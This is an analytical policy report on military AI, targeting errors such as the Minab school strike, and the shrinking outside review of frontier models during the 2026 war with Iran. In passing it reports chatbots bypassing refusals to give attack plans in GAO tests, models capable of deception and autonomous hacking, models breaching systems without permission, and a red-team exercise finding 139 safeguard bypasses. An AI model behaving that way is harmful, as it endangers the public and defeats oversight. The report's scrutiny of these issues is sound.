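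Hegseth asked for monthly reports on how quickly projects field AI, and said that future funding would depend mainly on figures for use and effect. He did not ask for a count of errors, at least in the unclassified text. The strategy's main projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed that date and had not disclosed the projects' status.

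### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, in the fourth month of the war, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced one that President Biden had signed in 2024. It also replaced the accompanying guidance, which had listed forbidden uses and required agencies to test high-impact systems before relying on them.

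Assurance, one of the four parts of Trump's policy, requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines each term. A robust system keeps working "outside intended operating conditions". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what AI developers call alignment. In January Hegseth had told his staff to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. In June Trump required steerable systems but also wanted the newest models in use "without delay". Neither explained what an official should do when a model is ready to field but nobody has yet shown that it is steerable.

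Trump gave the director of national intelligence and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The same officials had to write a joint strategy on AI risk. Trump also asked for a test range, if Congress funds it, and gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

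After the dispute with Anthropic, Trump wanted contracts to ensure that no supplier can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a model that stops working during a mission could get people killed. But this requirement also means that a developer who finds a dangerous fault in a deployed model cannot withdraw or correct it unless officials agree.

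Critics thought the memorandum had the wrong priorities. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a change from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused Trump of giving only lip service to civil liberties. Kane and Chaudhry complain that he made no office responsible for assurance and directed no funding for it. They are only partly right, since he did name the officials who must write the test methods. But he did not say who would run the tests or give anyone the power to hold back a model that failed them.

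### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff find, rank and assign targets. By 2026 it included Anthropic's Claude, which The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes as an additional reasoning layer. The military kept using Claude during the war in Iran despite Trump's order to stop.

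American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry say this was more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. They count 13,000 strikes over 38 days, while The Washington Institute counts more than 13,000 targets. The two counts differ in meaning because one target may need several strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds.

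AI also protected American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, credited it with getting warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. A long delay to test that tool would have left crews exposed to Iranian fire.

Speed has a less obvious effect on targeting mistakes. A military that works from a list of sites will sometimes strike the wrong one because its records are wrong:

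*expected wrong strikes = number of targets × share with a wrong record × share of those errors that reviewers miss*

Suppose 1% of records are wrong. If staff prepare 100 targets a day and catch 90% of the errors, they will strike a wrong site about once in ten days. If they prepare 1,000 a day and catch only half, they will strike five wrong sites a day. The danger is that reviewers with less time catch fewer errors; the faster pace alone would matter little if the campaign hit the same number of targets in the end. Fast software can hide this danger because it speeds up the preparation of a target but doesn't help a person check any faster whether the record is true.

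### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Accounts of the death toll differ. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. An earlier Bloomberg report in the same paper, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gives nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

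Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from officials who anonymously described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. They attributed it to a series of small failures, and some of them may have wanted to spread the blame. But satellite images and public documents support several parts of their account.

The school's entry in the official target database was out of date. The school stands on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database. Others looked at the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s, staff often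 have to enter information by hand, and its replacement is years late.

The administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. After negotiations collapsed, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. By comparison, the Pentagon took more than a year to update several thousand old targets in North Korea, starting in 2017. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel quoted in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, thinks haste is harder to excuse when targets are chosen in advance, especially if the attacker started the war by choice.

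**Most of the specialist reviewers had gone.** After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built teams to map where civilians were and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the programme began in 2022 and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Hegseth cut the staff of several such teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Their review was routine but not compulsory, and planners had also chosen to leave them out. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether the team would have spotted the school, though mapping the area around the target might have revealed it.

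**Some Centcom staff wrongly believed Maven would warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence.** Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir answered that supplying accurate data and spotting gaps in the intelligence were not its job, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule it out. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

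No published evidence shows that AI chose the school as a target. Human analysts had labelled the site as military years before, staff entered that label into Maven with many others, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Analysts, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it. According to The New Indian Express's summary of the officials' account, confidence was high at every stage because each reviewer saw the same wrong record. Requiring human approval for every strike does not help much when the human has no independent information.

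Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint can therefore both be right. Maven may have met its specification, and it could have passed a test of the software alone. The fault was in what users believed about it. Testers could have found this by planting known errors in a practice target list and counting how many staff caught with the software's help. The M16's acceptance tests had a similar gap.

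In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to consider the Minab strike a war crime, along with another American attack the same day. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes the White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly as responding that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The council created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's own government, so its findings are hard to dismiss as biased toward Iran.

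The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, which Cooper assigned to an Air Force general from outside his command. A person familiar with the matter said the general submitted it in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* carries a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed an intelligence review of the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played, and the Pentagon would not answer publicly while the investigation was open. In July, Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

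### A false report about a Chinese ship

A few weeks or months after Minab, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an error that an AI system did make. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The false intelligence report circulated across the military that spring and warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

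Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced the report, and called off the operation.

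One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. The claim about war may be an exaggeration, since a boarding might have ended in a diplomatic protest. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The Pentagon did not comment.

The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. Intelligence staff trust standard reports because trained people have normally checked the contents. Once the chatbot's guess was in that format, readers could not tell it from checked intelligence. Requiring analysts to label AI-produced findings would have taken almost no effort and might have stopped the report much earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces.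 The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said similar mistakes had happened before.

Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models do better, but a much lower error rate can be more dangerous if it leads analysts to stop checking. Researchers call this deference to machines automation bias.

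Boarding a Chinese vessel over nuclear cargo was a rare and obviously serious step, so someone rechecked the evidence and officials caught the mistake about the ship. They missed the mistake about the school, which was one of more than 1,000 targets on a list, and each reviewer had reason to think that others had checked it.

### Ukraine and Israel

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's defence ministry could take a year or more to approve a new weapon. During the war it cut the procedure for drones to weeks. Manufacturers still had to demonstrate their drones, but the ministry dropped much of the paperwork and repeated testing. Charities also gave units many drones that had not gone through the procedure.

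A long test would have been a poor safeguard in Ukraine, because Russian forces keep changing how they jam radio signals, and a drone that passed in January could be useless by summer. Soldiers do much of the review instead, by reporting what fails and ordering something else. Since 2024 the government has given units points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for equipment, so they tend to stop ordering badly designed drones. However, the points would not reveal a design that was unusually likely to hit a civilian.

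Some Ukrainian drones now use AI to steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has picked the target, so that jamming cannot stop them. If the software fails, the army usually loses a cheap drone near the front line. A cruise missile fired at a building from hundreds of miles away leaves much less room for error, so Ukraine's quick approvals are a weak argument for skipping checks on a system like Maven. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

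Israel had used AI to find targets before the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that one system had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. This system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. Another, Lavender, rates people by how likely they are to be militants.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a few hundred of its choices by hand and found roughly 90% of them correct, and the army approved its wide use. After that, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole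 list, Lavender would have marked some 3,700 people by mistake.

The army denied using AI that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target complies with international law and the army's own rules. The officers did not dispute that a human approved each name, but they disagreed with the army about how much checking this involved. No outsider has been able to inspect the records.

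According to the officers, the army did test Lavender, but commanders chose how many errors to accept and the people at risk had no say. Lavender is also the clearest case here of a war loosening a check, because the same army had been much stricter in the same territory a few months earlier. The officers recalled that approving an attack on a single person had previously taken a long investigation, and that the army relaxed this within weeks of the Hamas attack of 7 October.

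### What the war with Iran changed

The American changes are harder to attribute to a war, because Hegseth and his predecessors had made most of them before it started.

| What happened | When | Did the war with Iran cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts left the Minab record uncorrected | 2019 to 2026 | No |
| The Pentagon ended its civilian-harm programme | 2025 | No |
| Hegseth cut the operational test office | May 2025 | No |
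| Hegseth issued the AI strategy and created the Barrier Removal Board | January 2026 | No, though he asked for wartime attitudes to risk |
| Staff approved more than 1,000 targets within days | February 2026 | Yes |
| The Pentagon let seven more AI suppliers onto its most secret networks | May 2026 | Probably not, since it followed the dispute with Anthropic |
| Trump signed NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Unclear, as the text does not mention Iran |
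| Palantir added a check for bad intelligence to Maven | After the Minab strike | Yes, and it made review stricter |

Hegseth justified the strategy by a long race with America's adversaries, and Iran was not a serious competitor in AI. The race model therefore explains the strategy better than the war does, although Hegseth may already have thought in January that a war with Iran was likely. The war mattered mainly because it put the new policy to use immediately. Commanders needed 1,000 targets in days, and the civilian-harm teams that might have slowed them down had already lost most of their staff.

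The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April, weeks after the school strike. Under the new version, commands are to set guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider how they positively identify a target. Vetting, a separate step in which officials recheck the intelligence behind a target, remained optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

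### Were the barriers overdue for removal?

Kane and Chaudhry criticise the 30-day rule but think the Pentagon's non-statutory barriers to AI were "long overdue for removal". For example, a program that one office had approved often needed a new security approval before another could use it, and Hegseth told officials to accept each other's decisions. Dropping a duplicate check saves months and loses very little safety. Trump made a related complaint in his memorandum, that earlier administrations left the military dependent on single suppliers.

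Kane and Chaudhry consider removing old rules the easy half of the job. The Pentagon now has eight suppliers on its most secret networks but has not added evaluators, test facilities or lawyers to match. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, which favours moving faster, likewise notes that the strategy came without a matching budget. Without money for testers, officials can meet a 30-day deadline only by shortening the tests.

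The Minab case gives both sides some support. The haste of late February left too little time to check the list, but much of the problem came from the Pentagon's earlier slowness in fixing its target records. Software that compared old records with public maps might have flagged the school, and the Pentagon might have had such software years ago if it had moved faster. It announced such a project in June 2026. GAO had reported in 2020 that the target database could not meet current needs, and six years later commanders were still choosing targets from it.

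## Has outside scrutiny of frontier AI models shrunk since the Iran war began?

Since the Iran war began, independent evaluation of frontier AI models has probably grown while external scrutiny has shrunk. More American developers have agreed to let the government test their unreleased models, and officials have twice restricted who could use a new one. But the government now tells outsiders much less about its testing. The Pentagon's rules cover the AI that troops use, but companies sell most frontier models to the public. The review of these civilian models in 2026 helps show how war affects safety review, because the country at war also builds the leading systems. However, AI models also became much better at hacking within weeks of the first strikes on Iran, so the war may not explain all of the changes.

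### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also deals with protecting government networks, sharing information about software flaws and prosecuting criminals who hack with AI. For frontier models it sets out this procedure:

1. Three departments build classified tests of how well a model can hack. They are the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
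2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building passes that threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting CISA and the White House's advisers on cyber security and science.
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can repair their systems before more people get the model.

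Trump gave officials 60 days to set this up. Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out any compulsory licence or permit.

A model counts as "covered" only if it is skilled at hacking, so one that could help someone make a biological weapon but hacked poorly would not qualify. The tests also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A hacking test might have shown that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face breach had the skill, but not that they would use it without permission. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), says there is still no standard way to test how AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent finished its task can miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

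The Congressional Research Service also cautions that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find a danger. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems would also make those systems attractive to hackers.

The NSA is an unusual choice to assess AI models. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. Under the order, it helps write the test, and its director decides which models pass the threshold. The agency is also a customer for AI models. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said in August that it wanted "access to all the models", and ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) describes this as part of an effort to acquire the best AI sooner. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part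 in the testing programme or confirm whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

The NSA's involvement makes sense because its staff understand hacking and have security clearances, and its own networks are at risk. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that a joint exercise by Anthropic and American intelligence agencies found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model, Mythos, "broke into almost all of our classified systems". An anonymous official was more careful, telling the AP that finding a weakness did not mean Mythos could exploit it in that time. The NSA declined to comment, which leaves the public with these two accounts and no published report of the exercise.

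But an agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep a model's best methods to itself. Nobody has shown that the NSA has done this, and outsiders would have trouble finding out under a classified procedure.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's auditor. A developer's staff who lack a clearance might not learn how their own model scored. She contrasts this with drug approval, where regulators publish their criteria and keep records that courts and experts can eventually examine. She accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the test questions. These are strong reasons to hide the questions, but much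 weaker reasons to hide how many models the NSA has tested or what developers changed as a result.

### The centre that stopped publishing

In May, the tenth week of the war, CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Five large developers were then sharing unreleased models with it. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that CAISSI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Most private evaluators have much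 less access to models than CAISSI does.

The centre could publish its findings, but its agreements did not require it to. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. They also said the White House had already made the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements. The centre kept testing models internally.

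Officials gave a temporary reason for the pause in publishing. They were due to finish the testing framework by 1 August, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official told reporters that week it was ready. The centre had still not resumed publishing in November, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

By then the centre was also struggling. The White House had forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been filling in. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

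A security official could defend the silence on the grounds that criminals would use a public ranking of models by hacking skill to choose one, and that foreign spies might learn from a detailed report how the government tests. Some of the centre's supporters hope that reporting to the White House will bring it more influence and money. Critics fear that White House officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. So far there is no public evidence of either.

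However, the publication ban was much broader than the danger required, since officials stopped the centre from publishing any assessment when they could have asked it to remove only the sensitive parts. Scale AI could still publish the chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre. The ban didn't require anyone to waive a law or sign a public order, and it concealed the assessments of a centre that had already been short of resources for a long time.

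### Private rules and private orders

On 4 August, officials from Cairncross's office showed the finished framework to AI companies in a closed meeting at the White House. Representatives of more than ten companies attended, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The White House confirmed that only attendees would get the details. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been entirely final.

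The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports a leaked decision to leave open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, out of the framework. The government can still test these models after release without an agreement, but it loses its 30-day head start, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the exemption leaves American officials without early access to some of the closest rivals to American products.

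Cairncross argued that the framework had to be flexible so that companies and officials would share information. He said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the official process. This is a reasonable argument against detailed regulation, but it does not explain the secrecy, because officials can publish flexible guidance and revise it. A better argument for secrecy is that a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the threshold is classified, so it would stay hidden even if the rest of the framework were public. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

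Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The act exempts classified information and trade secrets, and the framework probably involves both, but neither exemption would obviously cover facts such as which office receives a model or how long it may keep a copy.

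In June the government also acted directly against two developers. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer, but said that the security problem the government had raised did not justify the directive. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to lift it. They called the models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". 高 reports that at the end of the month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners at the government's request, and that officials approved each partner.

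These were the strongest checks any American authority had placed on frontier models, and they delayed products that the companies wanted to sell. They also undermine the claim that the framework is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described it to Yicai as a soft compliance system, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House deems its model a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to assess models and why it had restricted Anthropic. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the June restrictions prevented serious attacks or merely punished a company already feuding with the administration.

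### The encryption warning

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, websites and armies rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for today's computers to solve without the key. Quantum computers, which are still mostly in research laboratories, might one day solve some of these problems, so NIST has issued new encryption standards designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

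On 2 December the NSA warned that AI was adding to this threat and issued a joint statement with CISA and Cairncross's office (both quoted in Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). AI companies had told the government about new discoveries that made some of today's encryption less secure, but these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. It did not reveal what the companies had found, and an official who spoke to Hindustan Times (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*) declined to name the companies.

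The security case for this closure is stronger than for any of the others. Publishing a way to break an encryption system before people have replaced it would help thieves, and the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies also expect criminals and hostile states to get comparable AI, so they want industry to upgrade first. Security researchers commonly handle software flaws this way, telling whoever can fix them before publishing.

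Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the advice. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that "we can't give you all the details yet", according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. In 1940, Gregory Breit's committee promised physicists that their papers would eventually be published, and Prince's "yet" is the closest anyone has come so far to promising the same for these findings.

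Anthropic had handled a similar discovery more openly a few days earlier. One of its models had found a theoretical line of attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main new standards. The company showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government, then published it for others to check. It said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

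This left people who run computer networks with a hard choice, because the NSA was urging them to adopt standards based on lattices just after Anthropic had reported a possible weakness in lattices. They could study Anthropic's result but not the discovery that was supposed to outweigh it. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. Keeping the discovery secret may well have been right, but it made the warning harder to act on.

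### What outsiders can still see

Developers have kept publishing system cards during the war. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice two months before it began. Their findings provide a baseline, but someone would have to repeat the survey to learn whether the cards have become less detailed.

The UK AI Security Institute also kept publishing. Around the beginning of August, when the American centre had published nothing for two months, the institute warned that leading models showed an unprecedented capacity to deceive and to attack systems on their own. The institute does not answer to the White House and has far more money than CAISI, but American companies decide whether to let it test their models before release.

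METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach and published their reports in August, though their access to OpenAI was limited. The Associated Press reported that CAISSI kept a low profile on such attacks.

In spring 2026, GAO staff tested four popular chatbots, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, without telling the developers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four refused some requests but eventually gave information that could help someone plan an attack, and that experts judged most of it viable. GAO published the findings late that year.

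The developers' objections have some merit. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had not measured what a person could find without AI, and that the chatbots had faced different scenarios, so the results cannot rank them. All four companies said their products had since improved. OpenAI reran the requests on a newer model, which refused the prompts behind the three answers OpenAI considered failures. Even so, GAO published a worrying result about named products while leaving out its prompts, the dangerous answers and which chatbot gave them. CAISI could publish its results this way too if officials let it. The White House could not stop GAO's report because GAO works for Congress.

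The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have also survived, including the Illinois rule on yearly outside audits. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and the administration thought about using federal funds to make states drop them. OpenAI also wants one federal standard to replace the state laws. Anthropic opposes this unless Congress passes something equally strong.

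The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of several companies signed in September, may add outside scrutiny. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Each company agreed to hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check whether its safety controls work, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary and sets no common testing method, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

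### The changes in order

| Date | What happened | Effect on outside review |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to government testing | More independent evaluation |
| Late 2024 onwards | NIST withholds a study of weaknesses in AI systems | Less external scrutiny |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order, including its compulsory reports | Less independent evaluation |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute CAISI | Little, as most duties stay |
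| December 2025 | Trump orders a list of burdensome state AI laws | A threat to state rules |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | More external scrutiny |
| **28 February 2026** | **The United States attacks Iran** | |
| April | The White House forces out the centre's new director | A weaker centre |
| 5 May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing | More independent evaluation |
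| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | More testing, under classification |
| June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing | Less external scrutiny |
| June | The government restricts new Anthropic and OpenAI models | Stronger review, for reasons outsiders cannot check |
| August | Officials show companies the framework in private | Less external scrutiny |
| August | The UK institute, METR and Redwood publish findings | More external scrutiny |
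| September | Companies sign the White House accord | A promise of outside auditors |
| After September | The administration refuses to release framework documents | Less external scrutiny |
| November | Press reports that the centre's staff informally answer to the White House | Less independence |
| Late 2026 | GAO publishes its test of chatbots | More external scrutiny |
| 2 December | The NSA warns about encryption and withholds the findings | Less external scrutiny |

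### How much did the war matter?

AI's growing hacking ability explains the timing better than the war does. The centre's work expanded in the war's first ten weeks. The closures began only in June, after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release widely. Gold reports that concern about Mythos helped persuade the White House to consider a formal review of new models. The government would probably have brought in the NSA even in peacetime, because an AI model had just found holes in its secret systems.

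That does not fully explain the silence, since officials could have classified the hacking tests and let CAISSI publish the rest. Office politics probably explains much of it. The executive order was a victory for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who wanted security officials to have more say in testing models. Some of their colleagues complained that it gave a new group the job the centre was already doing. Some officials also linked the April removal of the centre's director to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, his former employer.

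Officials were also withholding findings about AI well before the war. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise NIST helped run, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the study. People familiar with it said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former employee said such work was also very difficult to publish under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Its main role hardly changed, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the new name as a move away from safety and towards speed.

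The centre's staff were still testing models but had instructions not to publish, so staff turnover did not cause the lack of publications. Turnover did weaken the centre, and it may help to explain why nobody with enough standing got the instruction reversed.

Lobbying may explain why the rules require so little of companies, but there is little sign that companies asked for the centre's reports to stop. OpenAI pressed officials to preserve the centre and Congress to fund it better, so at least one large developer wanted more government testing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. Nvidia and other companies defended open-weight models, and the framework then left those models out.

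There is little direct evidence that the war reduced outside scrutiny. The executive order does not mention Iran, and none of the officials quoted on CAISSI or the framework gave the war as a reason. Cutting back review to win a race would also have meant releasing American models sooner, but in June the government restricted new models from two developers. The war clearly affected related matters. The appeals court in Washington cited it when it let the Pentagon keep treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

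The war could still have had an indirect effect. Officials who fear Iranian cyberattacks have more reason to keep hacking tools and software flaws secret, and a wartime president may listen more to his security staff than to a small civilian testing centre. Either effect would be hard to find in public documents. On present evidence, the war explains at most a small part of the new secrecy, and officials might well have made the same choices without it.

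The end of the war would better test its effect. If CAISSI resumed publishing soon after a peace with Iran, while models were still getting better at hacking, the war would look like a more important cause than it does now.

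## Would a war between AI powers end independent review?

An AI power is a state whose companies or laboratories develop frontier models, which for now mainly means the United States and China. Iran is not one, so American officials had no reason in 2026 to fear that the enemy would overtake them in AI, but they would in a war with China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, is the most likely place for such a war to start. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* describes a 2026 report to Congress that found Chinese forces moving steadily towards their target of being ready to invade the island by 2027. That does not mean China has decided to invade, and President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping were still holding summits in 2026.

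The argument that such a war would end independent review has five steps:

1. The war would make frontier AI a decisive military asset.
2. The state would take control of frontier AI and classify it.
3. Outside reviewers depend on voluntary access and would lose it.
4. Reviewers inside the state's project would be too few, or too dependent on its leaders, to replace them.
5. Dangerous faults, including misalignment, would therefore go unfound.

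The whole argument is less likely to be right than any single step in it. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one third.

### Would AI decide the war?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a war between AI powers would end independent review. In "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI systems much smarter than humans would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a conflict.

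The Cipher Brief takes nearly the opposite view of today's models. Estimates put Chinese open models three to seven months behind the best American ones, but armed forces need years to turn better software into an advantage in battle. Once both sides have good enough models, the side that connects them to its data and command systems sooner gains more than the side with the most capable model.

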